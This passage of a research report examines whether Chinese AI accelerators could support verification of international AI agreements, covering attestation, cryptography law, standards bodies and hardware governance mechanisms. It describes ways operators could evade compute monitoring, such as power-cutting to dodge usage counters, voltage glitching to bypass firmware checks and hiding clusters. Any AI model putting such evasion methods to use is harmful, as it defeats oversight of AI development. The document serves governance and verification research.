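| Needed for the check | Hygon DCU | Huawei Ascend | Chinese cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software for SM2 and SM3 | Public | Public, if Ascend uses them | None |
| Report format | Public, except the meaning of "measure" | Not known to be public | From the maker, once per format |
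| Root certificate | Public | Not known to be public | From the maker, once |
| Certificate for the chip | On Hygon's server | Unknown | From the maker, once per chip |
| Revocation data | Not part of the DCU check | Unknown | From the maker, continually |
| Reference hashes | Not known to be public | Unknown | From the maker, for each firmware version |
| Fresh report | Requires access to the chip | Requires access to the chip | From the owner, each time |

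The mandates affect which algorithm the chip uses, but the inspector's difficulties come from the maker's control of certificates and firmware. The last column would stay the same if both makers switched to ECDSA. The mandates therefore do not prevent cross-border verification of ordinary commercial systems.

Huawei could probably produce SM2-signed reports if customers wanted them. Kunpeng's *免加密卡,鲲鹏TEE内生国密高性价比参考实践* (2026) describes a module that performs Chinese cryptography inside the processor's TEE, so the server doesn't need a separate encryption card. Huawei says the module meets the requirements for level 2 of the national certification. However, the module serves applications, and Huawei does not say that the module signs attestations.

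### TCM, TPCM and trusted computing 3.0

A Chinese server may contain a second source of signed reports, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), which is China's counterpart to the TPM. Much like a TPM, it holds keys and signs recorded hashes, using the SM algorithms. Also like a TPM, it does not stop the processor if a hash is wrong.

The Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM) has more power because it starts before the main processor, measures the first firmware and can refuse to let the machine boot. According to Kunpeng, "trusted computing 3.0" builds on a TCM and uses the TPCM as the root of trust. The server then has a computing component, which runs the customer's software, and a parallel security component, which contains the TPCM and checks the computing component layer by layer. The security component can also limit the computer to approved programs. Huawei offers both this approach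 and TPM-based measurement on Kunpeng, depending on what the customer needs.

Neither the Cryptography Law nor the Regulations reserve these modules for Chinese-owned makers. The Law promises foreign-invested companies equal treatment and forbids officials from forcing them to hand over commercial cryptography technology. A foreign company would still need Chinese certification to supply critical infrastructure, and a purchase that might affect national security needs a security review. Chinese makers therefore have a large practical advantage.

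A TPCM installed alongside an accelerator would mainly attest to the host's state. It could measure the BIOS and the accelerator's driver, but the accelerator normally loads its firmware from its own memory, which the TPCM may not be able to read. If the accelerator can produce its own attestation report, the TPCM could request it and record a hash of it. The accelerator would still need its own root of trust, and the verifier would also have to trust the TPCM's maker.

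A TPCM that blocks unapproved software could help enforce an agreement if both governments controlled the approved list. If only the owner controlled the list, the TPCM would give the foreign verifier little more than another signed hash.

### Who may certify the chip's key?

China licenses certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for other people's keys. New measures took effect on 1 July 2026 and replaced rules from 2009, according to USITO's *SCA Released Administrative Measures for the Use of Cryptography* (2026). Authorities that serve government bodies face stricter conditions. The State Cryptography Administration's *电子政务电子认证服务管理办法* (2024) requires them to have state approval and keep their certification systems in China.

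These rules are aimed mainly at electronic signatures on contracts and official documents. An industry ministry draft, *电子认证服务管理办法（征求意见稿）*, would require an authority to have at least 60 specialist staff and 70 million yuan in registered capital, but it excludes activities that only identify a certificate's holder. A certificate that says "this key belongs to DCU number 1234" seems to fit that exception, so Hygon and Huawei probably don't need such a licence to certify their own chips. However, the draft does not mention chips, and the final text may differ.

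A foreign inspectorate could avoid the licensing question by certifying the keys from abroad. The Regulations apply to activities in China, and the common certificate format lets an authority use ECDSA to sign a certificate for an SM2 key. Inspectors could watch the chips generate their keys, record the public keys and issue the certificates in Geneva. But they would have to be at the factory or the data centre, which requires Chinese consent regardless of the licensing rules.

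The certificates would make forgery harder only if inspectors also confirmed that each chip generates its own key and cannot export it.

### Can one chip sign with both SM2 and ECDSA?

A chip could hold two keys and sign every report twice, once with SM2 for Chinese regulators and once with ECDSA for foreign ones. Neither the Cryptography Law nor the Regulations forbids this, so it is probably lawful in an ordinary commercial data centre.

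The answer is less certain for critical infrastructure. Its operators may use only algorithms that have passed state review, and neither the Regulations nor the 2025 rules makes an exception for a second signature meant for foreign verifiers. A regulator might treat the ECDSA key as use of an unapproved algorithm, or might ignore it because SM2 already provides the required protection. The two governments could settle this in writing when they negotiate an agreement.

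The second signature has to cover the same report and the same nonce. Otherwise an owner could send one set of measurements to a Chinese verifier and another to a foreign one, each with a valid signature. Dual signing also gives inspectors two keys to protect and two certificate chains to check, which may be more trouble than installing a library that supports SM2.

### What may cross the border

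The inspector uses public keys, certificates and hashes, which reveal almost nothing about how the chip protects its secrets, and nobody needs to send a private key abroad. China added import and export lists for commercial cryptography to its catalogue of dual-use goods in January 2021, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun. A signed report is the output of a cryptographic product, not the product itself, so it very likely needs no export licence. Chinese laws on sending data abroad might still apply if the report revealed something sensitive about the data centre.

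Design documents are a harder case because a description of how a security block stores its keys could count as cryptographic technology. 吴, 马 and colleagues warn in *商用密码的出口合规之路* that even sharing such technology with a foreign parent company can raise legal questions. An applicant for an export licence must supply the contract, a technical description and proof of who will use the technology and for what. The commerce ministry has 45 working days to decide. If the export would have a major effect on national security or foreign policy, the State Council decides and has no deadline.

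The verifier also could not expect to get these documents from a Chinese laboratory, because laboratories must keep confidential any commercial secrets they learn during testing. The translation in China Daily also says officials may not require companies to reveal source code. Neither rule stops a maker from choosing to show inspectors its own code, though the export rules must also allow it.

Equipment that inspectors bring into China could be subject to its import list, which covers only cryptography that can encrypt and that concerns national security or public interests, and exempts mass-market consumer products. A device that only checks signatures would probably fall outside the list, but a purpose-built inspection device that encrypts its results might need a licence. 傅 and colleagues say it is still unclear how the rules apply to downloaded software.

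### Would foreign governments accept an SM2 signature?

American federal standards approve ECDSA and several other signature algorithms but not SM2. An American agency bound by those standards might need an exemption, or a clause in the agreement that allows it to rely on SM2. An international inspectorate could set its own rules.

Some verifiers may suspect that the Chinese state chose SM2's constants to create a weakness only it knows about, as people have suspected of American standards. No practical attack using such a weakness is publicly known, and it would add little to what China could already do through a cooperative maker that holds the root key. It would matter more if inspectors, rather than the maker, had certified the chips' keys, because a forger could then recover a certified key without touching the chip. Signing with both algorithms would protect against this, since the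 forger would have to break both.

A large enough quantum computer could calculate an SM2 or ECDSA private key from the public key. China began looking for replacements in February 2025. The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards accepted proposals for public-key and hash algorithms until 30 June 2026 and plans a similar call for block ciphers. It invites public comment and encourages foreign researchers to help design the algorithms, so foreign verifiers should be able to check the next generation of signatures too.

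Chips already installed may be harder to convert. A firmware update could add a new signature algorithm to an accelerator, but its boot ROM would still use SM2 to check firmware. Someone who broke SM2 could sign malicious firmware that the boot ROM would accept, and that firmware could then misuse the new algorithm's signing key.

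## Do Chinese chipmakers take part in the bodies that write attestation standards?

Huawei takes part in these bodies, and its engineers helped write some of the main documents. Alibaba belongs to several of the same organisations, but there is little record of Hygon or Cambricon taking part. Common standards help a foreign verifier because the same software can check reports from different makers.

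### Who writes which standard

| Body | Main work on attestation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Computing Group | TPM, DICE | Security chips for servers; deriving a device's keys from its firmware |
| DMTF | SPDM | Messages by which a host authenticates a device |
| PCI-SIG | TDISP | Attaching a PCIe device to a confidential virtual machine |
| IETF working group on remote attestation | Architecture and report formats | The roles of device, maker and verifier |
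| Confidential Computing Consortium | Definitions and open-source projects | Computing inside hardware TEEs |
| Open Compute Project | Caliptra, S.A.F.E. | An open root of trust; independent firmware reviews |

The standards are designed to fit together. SPDM includes input from PCI-SIG, the Open Compute Project and others, according to the Trusted Computing Group. A draft of the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026) defines extra certificate fields that hold a device's measurements. Since SPDM already carries certificates, it can deliver these measurements without a new message type.

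Chipmakers can use these bodies' standards without joining them. The Trusted Computing Group lets anyone download and implement its specifications for free. Members can also influence the text, see drafts, and license one another's patents on reasonable terms.

### How SPDM and TDISP attach an accelerator

Suppose a confidential virtual machine needs an accelerator. Trusted software on the host begins with SPDM:

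1. The host and the accelerator agree on a protocol version and algorithms. The choices include SM2 and SM3, as a test in Ellisys' *SPDM V1 4* shows.
2. The host requests the accelerator's certificates and checks that they lead to a root it trusts.
3. The host sends a nonce as a challenge, and the accelerator signs a response.
4. The host sends another nonce and asks for measurements. The accelerator returns signed hashes of its firmware and settings.
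5. The two chips agree on temporary keys and open an encrypted session. The accelerator signs its part of this exchange, which defeats a fake card that only relays messages.

TDISP then ties the accelerator to the virtual machine:

6. The host uses the session to set up encryption on the PCIe link.
7. The host tells the accelerator to lock its configuration.
8. The virtual machine reads a report on the locked configuration and decides whether to accept the device.
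9. The accelerator starts work and can now access the virtual machine's private memory. If someone changes a locked setting, the accelerator leaves this state and the process has to start again.

The signature in step 3 also protects step 1, because it covers the earlier messages:

signature = Sign( device key, H( all messages so far ) )

A hostile operator between the two chips could delete the strongest algorithms from the host's list. The accelerator would then sign a hash of the shortened list, but the host would compute a hash of the full list, so the check would fail.

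All of this happens inside one server, so a verifier abroad still needs the host to forward the signed measurements.

### Do Chinese accelerators support these protocols?

No publicly known document says that Ascend, Hygon's DCU or Cambricon's cards support SPDM or TDISP. Hygon's public code uses its own report format for the DCU. Huawei's platform for combining Ascend and Kunpeng has an unnamed security protocol on the bus. This protocol could be SPDM or one that Huawei designed itself.

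The best-documented use of SPDM in a Chinese data centre is on American chips. The log in Alibaba Cloud's guide to its Nvidia machines shows the program comparing its nonce with the one in the SPDM measurement request. The machines probably don't use TDISP. Customers following the guide enlarge an unencrypted memory area for exchanging data with devices, from at most 1 gigabyte to 8. An accelerator attached with TDISP could access private memory directly and wouldn't need this area.

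Huawei developed CoDA, which does the filtering in the Kunpeng processor, instead of waiting for TDISP. In September 2025 it gave three reasons: TDISP and similar schemes generally need coordinated upgrades to chips or protocol software, bus standards change slowly, and the surrounding ecosystem was immature.

The last point has independent support. In the talk *PCI Device Authentication and Encryption*, Poirier (2025) told Linux developers that they still had to work out how to authenticate such devices "without building a monster". The need for coordinated upgrades is a weaker excuse for Huawei than for most companies, because Huawei designs both the processor and the accelerator. It may simply have wanted something that worked with the many cards its customers already owned.

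TDISP is a PCIe standard, so on Ascend it would protect the link to the host but not Huawei's own links between NPUs.

### What the four companies have contributed

The table distinguishes between belonging to a body, writing its documents, and using its standards in products. "None found" does not rule out involvement, especially in the Open Compute Project, whose current member list may include any of the four chipmakers.

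| Company | Membership | Authorship | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Trusted Computing Group board, 2016 to at least 2023; Confidential Computing Consortium, 2019; DMTF's Redfish Forum, 2026 | IETF architecture, 2023; Trusted Computing Group overview, 2024 | TPM attestation on Kunpeng; DICE claimed for Ascend |
| Alibaba | Trusted Computing Group, 2016; Confidential Computing Consortium, 2019; Redfish Forum, 2026 | None found | SPDM with Nvidia GPUs; DICE in its PRoT810 security chip |
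| Hygon | Probably PCI-SIG | None found | Own report formats for CSV and the DCU |
| Cambricon | Probably PCI-SIG | None found | None found |

The PCI-SIG entries are inferred from vendor IDs, the numbers that identify the maker of a PCIe device. PCI-SIG issues these mainly to its members. Linux lists one for Hygon, and Cambricon would need one for its cards.

Huawei's strongest record of participation is in the Trusted Computing Group. The group says Huawei joined its board in 2016. It reserves board seats for Promoters, its top membership level. A software company belonging to Alibaba's shopping site Taobao joined the group the same year.

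Silviu Vlasceanu, who led Huawei's research on trusted computing, had served on the board and the technical committee for seven years by October 2023. *TCG Standards for Zero-Trust* (Vlasceanu, 2023) also lists him as co-chair of the working group on recovering devices after an attack. According to his biography there, his team helped bring TPM and DICE technology to Huawei's routers, server processors, BMCs and base stations. The biography doesn't mention accelerators, but it is short and may leave things out.

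DMTF (2022) lists Vlasceanu among the people managing the Trusted Computing Group's joint work with DMTF. He also contributed to the Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024), which compares the TPM, DICE and a slimmed-down alternative to the TPM.

Huawei may have become less active since then. The ten contributors to the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) came from companies and institutes such as AMD, Intel, Nvidia and Samsung, and none came from mainland China. One document is weak evidence that Huawei has withdrawn, since each working group has its own regular participants. It is unclear whether Huawei still has its board seat in late 2026.

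Companies cannot join the IETF, so people take part as individuals. Wei Pan of Huawei co-wrote its remote attestation architecture, published in January 2023, with Birkholz, Thaler and two others. The document's description of how a verifier comes to trust a manufacturer is therefore partly Huawei's own work, which could reduce argument over definitions in a negotiation.

The remaining evidence is limited to membership. Alibaba and Huawei were founding premier members of the Confidential Computing Consortium (2019), and Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent joined at the general level. Alibaba and Huawei also support the Redfish Forum, a DMTF group that writes standards for remote server management. That does not show that either company worked on SPDM. Huawei once sat on DMTF's board, but Lenovo is the only Chinese company on it now.

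### How the Entity List affected standards work

After the US put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American engineers could no longer be sure what they were allowed to discuss with Huawei's staff, because export rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods. An Intel engineer who explained an unpublished design at a meeting with Huawei might have needed a licence, even if the meeting was in Europe.

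Some organisations reacted at once. The Wi-Fi Alliance, for example, briefly restricted Huawei's participation in 2019. The risk was greatest for bodies that share drafts only with members. US rules generally don't control published technology, so an open body like the IETF, which publishes its drafts and discussions online, faced less risk.

The uncertainty also hurt the US, because Huawei would have more influence over the resulting standards if its engineers kept attending meetings while American engineers stayed silent or stayed away. In June 2020, the Commerce Department therefore allowed companies to share less sensitive technology with Huawei without a licence when developing or revising a standard.

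That permission did not cover Hygon, which had been on the list since June 2019. In September 2022, the department extended it to everyone on the Entity List and widened it to include software and some encryption technology, which attestation standards often involve. Cambricon was added to the list three months later, when the wider permission was already in place.

Both rules cover only work on the standard, so neither lets an American company help Huawei build SPDM into an Ascend chip. The listing does not seem to have driven Huawei out of the Trusted Computing Group, since Vlasceanu served on its board from before the listing to well after it.

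### China's own committees and communities

Chinese chipmakers also write standards at home. SESEC's *SACTC28 5th Committee Roster* (2026) lists employees of Huawei, Hygon, Alibaba Cloud and the server makers Inspur and H3C as members of the national committee for information technology. This is the clearest evidence that Hygon takes part in any standards body. However, the committee covers computing in general, and a separate one deals with cybersecurity.

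Much of the practical work takes place in open-source communities. Hygon's developers added CSV attestation to a Chinese version of Linux in OpenAnolis, a community that Alibaba helped found. Its rival openEuler, which Huawei started, hosts tools for checking Kunpeng servers.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Huawei launches open-source Kunpeng Security Libraries project* (2022) describes how these tools worked in May 2022. A program on each server collected TPM reports and sent them to a central service for checking. Attestation of whole servers was finished, but attestation of PCIe devices, which would include most accelerator cards, was at an early design stage. Huawei planned to add DICE and the Chinese TCM and TPCM modules later.

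The service can also extract reference values automatically. This is convenient for a company checking its own machines, but a foreign verifier should be careful with it. If the values come from the server under inspection, a match shows only that nothing has changed since they were recorded, and someone could have altered the server before then.

A third community, openUBMC, develops open-source BMC firmware. It published the June 2025 post in which 李, the Huawei security specialist, listed trust chain transfer, secure signatures and code cross-auditing as China's major gaps. 李 added that roots of trust differ between devices, which makes it hard for them to work together.

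Chinese companies sign firmware, and openUBMC has tools for doing so. The gap is more likely in supporting practices, such as shared signing rules and outside review of the code. 李 points to two foreign examples, Microsoft's logo certification and the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme. Under S.A.F.E., a maker has an approved outside laboratory review its firmware, and the laboratory publishes a signed summary with the hash of the version it examined. A verifier can then compare a chip's report with the laboratory's hash.

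The post promotes openUBMC, so 李 had a reason to describe problems that the community hopes to solve. But as a Huawei employee, 李 had little reason to invent weaknesses in China's industry. 李 expects makers to standardise external roots of trust and open-source the built-in ones. That would help foreign verifiers.

### What participation is worth to a verifier

Shared formats mainly reduce a verifier's work. According to the Trusted Computing Group's draft *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), one list of reference values can match reports from a whole product family. For 10,000 identical accelerators, a verifier would then need 10,000 device certificates but only one list for each firmware version. If Ascend and the DCU both used SPDM, the same program could query both.

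A Chinese chipmaker could now adopt SPDM as an international standard rather than as an American-led group's specification. DMTF reports that ISO and IEC have published SPDM version 1.3.1 and related documents as ISO/IEC 25706:2026. That may make SPDM easier for Beijing to accept, although China developed its own module despite an international standard for the TPM.

Taking part in standards bodies is a poor guide to how much a company discloses. Hygon has no known role in the Trusted Computing Group, but it has disclosed more about its accelerator's attestation reports than Huawei, which spent years on the group's board.

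Taking part in standards bodies is an even poorer guide to a chipmaker's honesty. A maker that holds the root key could issue a false report in a standard format, and it would be just as easy to read as a true one. According to the draft framework, part of the trust has to come from outside the protocol, through "design reviews, manufacturing process audits, and physical security".

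## What would these chips still need to carry verifiable governance features?

Under proposals for verifying AI agreements, a verifier needs a signed statement about a chip's firmware and evidence of how much the chip computed, which other chips it worked with, and whether anyone has opened it. No public document shows a Chinese accelerator reporting all of this. Firmware or a sealed case could supply much of what is missing, but the maker's sole control of the keys is harder to remove.

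### What the proposals ask for

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven would put inspectors in data centres. Four would use verification features inside the chips, and the same four would add measuring devices outside them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, describes six separate ways to check compliance: chip features, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. It identifies untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for the chip features, which is the difficulty with Ascend.

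The most detailed hardware proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, introduced in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). It adds a small processor that monitors the accelerator and checks compliance with agreed rules, and an enclosure that reveals tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists 25 requirements for such a system, including accurate timekeeping, a secure update process and a way for third parties to check that it works. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that each chip should generate its own key and have usage meters that its owner cannot reset.

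The table condenses these demands into seven requirements. "Met" means outsiders can check the feature with public tools. "Partly met" means the maker has claimed or documented some of it, and "absent" means published material shows it is missing.

| Requirement | Ascend | Hygon DCU | Cambricon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique identity with a certified key | Partly met: claimed, but no public certificates known | Met on supported models | Not documented |
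| Attested firmware | Partly met: claimed, but no public report format known | Partly met: the "measure" field has no definition | Not documented |
| Record of workloads or operations | Not documented in products | Not documented | Not documented |
| Record of linked chips | Partly met: Unisec checks a group's members, but no signed list is known | Not documented | Not documented |
| Block on old firmware | Partly met: documented for related firmware | Not documented | Not documented |
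| Resistance to an owner with physical access | Partly met: claimed, but no public test known | Not documented | Not documented |
| Keys that no single party controls | Not documented; Huawei probably controls the root key | Absent: the certificate chain ends at Hygon's root | Not documented |

Cambricon's column may say more about its publications than about its chips.

Commercial designs fall furthest short in protecting against attackers with physical access. O'Gara and colleagues note that today's TEEs are not designed to withstand an untrusted operator who has sole physical control of the hardware. Petrie and Aarne describe a common and fairly simple attack in which the attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage as it checks the signature, so that the check wrongly passes. The Dutch laboratory that examined Huawei's boot code did not try this attack. Recent physical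 attacks on commercial TEEs imply that a determined owner may be able to copy an attestation key out of a genuine chip and sign false reports with it.

A verifier may not need perfect protection, however. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that tampering only has to leave evidence, as in nuclear inspections. An owner hiding a large training run would normally have to alter many chips, and inspectors need to find only one. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that if the rule limits how many chips may work together, a few altered devices could secretly pass training results between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

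### A declaration about 1,000 Ascend chips

Suppose a Chinese operator declares that 1,000 Ascend chips ran only inference in November. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and the operator uses 40% of that capacity, the chips perform

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 10²⁴ operations

in the month. That is a tenth of the 10²⁵ operations above which, as Ansari explains, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. One false declaration of this size would therefore not hide a frontier training run, but ten months of them might.

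Assume also that the chips have every feature Huawei describes, and that Huawei adds firmware to record each program they run. The statement then reaches a foreign verifier as follows:

1. Each chip has a signing key with a certificate. The verifier takes Huawei's word that the key belongs to a real chip and that nobody kept a copy.
2. The chip hashes its firmware at start-up. The verifier takes Huawei's word that the boot code records the true hash and that the official firmware is honest.
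3. Through November, the chip records the hash of every program and counts its operations. The verifier takes Huawei's word that the record is complete and that the owner cannot reset it.
4. The verifier sends a nonce on 1 November and another on 1 December, and each chip promptly signs its running totals. The difference between the totals covers the month, so the verifier does not need to trust a clock in the chip.
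5. The operator shows inspectors the programs behind the hashes, and they look for the backward and update passes that training needs. If they compile the programs with Huawei's compiler, they take Huawei's word that it translates them faithfully.
6. The verifier checks the signatures, looks for revoked certificates and compares the firmware hashes with reference values. The root certificate, the revocation list and the reference values all come from Huawei.
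7. The verifier asks whether the operator has other chips. Huawei's sales records would be the obvious source, so this too depends on Huawei's word.

Only the exchange of nonces in step 4 adds no new reliance on Huawei.

With the features publicly known today, the process would stop at step 3. The prototype on the 910A checks tasks but keeps no signed record of them. Huawei's HSM 2.0 has an audit log, but it covers events such as service requests and user access, not training steps. Huawei also says its computing infrastructure can detect "mining", presumably of cryptocurrency, so it may have some way to recognise an unwanted workload. Huawei does not explain the method or say whether it works on Ascend.

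Inspectors could instead try to recognise training from power use and network traffic. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who disguises the training.

Step 7 has a different weakness. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on chip use work only on monitored chips and cannot rule out secret data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones. A second group of 1,000 accelerators in an ordinary warehouse might never be noticed.

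Even a true declaration that chips run only inference could mislead, because those chips can write the text or solve the practice problems that another data centre uses to train its next model. An agreement that restricts training would have to specify whether this counts as training.

### Counting operations when the owner wants to cheat

A usage counter has to keep its total when the power is cut. Flash memory can store the total, but it wears out if the chip writes to it constantly. If the chip saved its total once an hour, an owner could cut the power after 59 minutes and keep nearly an hour of use off the count each time. O'Gara and colleagues suggest rounding the count up at every restart. If the chip added a full hour's worth of operations, the owner would gain nothing by cutting the power, but an honest owner would lose a little allowance after each accidental power failure.

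Adding up the work of several chips is harder. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a chip that performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only one total, the first might add the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 operations instead of 3,000.

Their solution is to send a list with the data:

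first chip: 2,000; second chip: 1,000

When two lists include the same chip, the receiver keeps the higher figure instead of adding the two. A list for a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes. Such lists could also be used to tell one large training run from ten smaller ones, which task attestation cannot do.

The owner could still save a half-trained model, load it as "new data" and restart the count from zero. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose having auditors check incoming data, or delaying it by months to slow down any attempt to split a large run.

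Huawei could probably add a basic counter to existing chips in firmware, but it could also release firmware that counts wrongly. A dedicated counting circuit would be harder for the owner to alter, but it would require new chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres.

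### Sharing control of keys and firmware

The quickest way to reduce Huawei's control is to add a second certificate to each chip's existing key. Inspectors would visit the data centre, send each chip a nonce, check the signed answer and certify the chip's public key. At two minutes per chip, 1,000 chips would take about 33 hours. Huawei could then no longer use a laptop to impersonate a nonexistent chip, because the fake chip's key would lack the second certificate. It could still forge reports from the real chips if it had kept copies of their private keys.

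For future chips, both sides could attend a joint key ceremony, a witnessed session in which a device receives or generates its keys. Each side would supply random data, and the chip would mix it with its own so that neither side knew the resulting secret. The ceremony would require newly made chips, because the fuses in existing chips already hold their secrets. It may not require a new circuit design if Ascend can already generate secrets this way.

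Witnesses would also have to know that the chips match the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing about one finished device in every 1,000, including detailed images of some of them. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance of sampling at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

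A smaller batch would be much more likely to get through, so a site with only 1,000 chips would need a far higher sampling rate.

With reproducible firmware, both sides could read the source code, compile it into the identical image, and use that image to check the hash in an attestation report. This needs no new silicon, but Huawei would have to disclose the source and explain which form of its encrypted firmware the chip hashes. To expose fewer trade secrets, Huawei could follow Petrie and Aarne by putting the checking functions in a small separate processor whose design it can publish.

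The two sides could also share control of firmware updates. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, a chip accepts new firmware only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. If Huawei and a foreign inspectorate both had to sign, neither could change the firmware alone, but either could block an urgent security fix. Adding a neutral third party and requiring two of three signatures would prevent either side from blocking a fix alone, but it would also let the third party and one side approve firmware that the other side opposes.

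If an agreement only needs honest reports, the verifier could start by rejecting any report from firmware it had not approved, without changing the chip. This fails if Huawei can sign a version of the HSM firmware that uses the same attestation key and falsely reports the approved hash. DICE would prevent this if Ascend derives the key from the hash of the HSM firmware, but Huawei does not say whether Ascend does so.

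Otherwise the chip itself has to check both signatures, beginning with its boot ROM, which nobody can change after manufacture. Huawei mentions the "digital signature(s)" on HSM firmware and a "redundant authentication configuration" in one-time memory. This is a small hint that the HSM might be able to require two signatures, but Huawei explains neither phrase, and both keys might belong to Huawei.

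Beijing would probably resist giving foreigners a veto over the firmware in its data centres. It has already summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. A foreign right to reject attestation reports is easier to accept because it cannot stop a chip from working.

### A sealed module around the accelerator

In September 2025, a company belonging to Ant Group and the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) applied for a Chinese patent on a different approach. Instead of changing the accelerator, their patent application puts it in a sealed case with a separate security chip:

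1. A sensor detects when someone opens the case. It could be a switch or a light detector, for example.
2. The security chip stores either a mark that the case has been open or a count of the openings, in memory that software cannot freely erase.
3. When a verifier asks for a report, the security chip hashes this record together with details such as the module's firmware and settings, and signs the result.
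4. If the report passes, the module encrypts everything that travels between the case and the host. Data is unencrypted only inside the case, between the module and the accelerator.

This could work even with an accelerator that cannot attest. It also gives the verifier some influence over the certificates. In one version, the security chip generates a signing key at the verifier's request, and the verifier obtains a certificate for that key from a certificate authority, which could in principle be a foreign inspectorate. The verifier would still have to trust the maker of the security chip.

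The report covers the module and its case but not what the accelerator computes. However, all traffic between the accelerator and the host passes through the module unencrypted, so a more advanced version could hash each program on its way to the accelerator. The record of programs in the 1,000-chip example would then no longer depend on Huawei's firmware.

The application allows the module to encrypt traffic with another accelerator, but the Ascend 950's direct links are probably far too fast for a small module to encrypt. The application also does not mention a battery, so the sensor might miss someone opening the case while the power is off. It allows authorised replacement of the accelerator, so inspectors would have to compare the number of openings with repair records.

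The two governments might also disagree about who makes the security chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They also suggest putting one side's enclosure inside the other's. This might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the device's cost. Petrie and Aarne believe that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they cannot estimate what this would cost per device.

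A whole cluster could share one monitoring point instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records network traffic for later checks. The accelerators would need no changes, but someone would have to make sure no cable bypassed the gateway.

| Addition | New silicon in the accelerator? | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Second certificate on an existing key | No | Inspectors need access to every chip |
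| Joint key ceremony | Newly made chips, perhaps of the same design | Witnesses at the factory |
| Reproducible firmware | No | Huawei discloses source code and build tools |
| Two signatures on every update | Probably, for a new boot ROM | Firmware can add the check at later stages |
| Usage counter | Only for a strong version | Firmware for a basic version |
| Sealed external module | No | New packaging and a separate security chip |

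### Could these chips serve soon?

On the optimistic view, little of this needs to be invented. Huawei designs the accelerator, the host processor, the links and the firmware, so it can change them together. Its researchers have already added isolation and task checks to the 910A without new hardware. Hygon's DCU already signs reports that foreigners can check. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million could deploy a retrofitted system within two to four years if the system proved easy to connect to existing hardware.

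The evidence also does not need to be perfect, because inspectors can choose cards at random, meters can show whether the reported work matches the electricity used, and engineers can report cheating. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, chips that inspectors cannot verify stay switched off, and the last resort is to shut down the whole facility. To cheat, an operator would have to defeat all these checks at once, for months, without anyone reporting it.

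The pessimistic case is that every fix made in Huawei's firmware depends on Huawei, the party the verifier has most reason to doubt. Huawei can sign another version at any time, and the Chinese government can order it to. The changes that would limit Huawei's control need witnesses in Chinese factories or new boot code, and foreign suppliers have little leverage to demand either. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier, counted from when the manufacturer starts work. During that time, the unverified chips already sold would remain useful, and better algorithms would let smaller hidden clusters do more. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

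The pessimistic case is stronger for a report that an Ascend chip signs by itself, because relying on that report requires trusting Huawei, however well the chip is engineered. The case is weaker for a sealed module that both sides have examined and whose keys inspectors have certified. The accelerator inside that module could be almost any chip, including one whose maker publishes nothing about its security.
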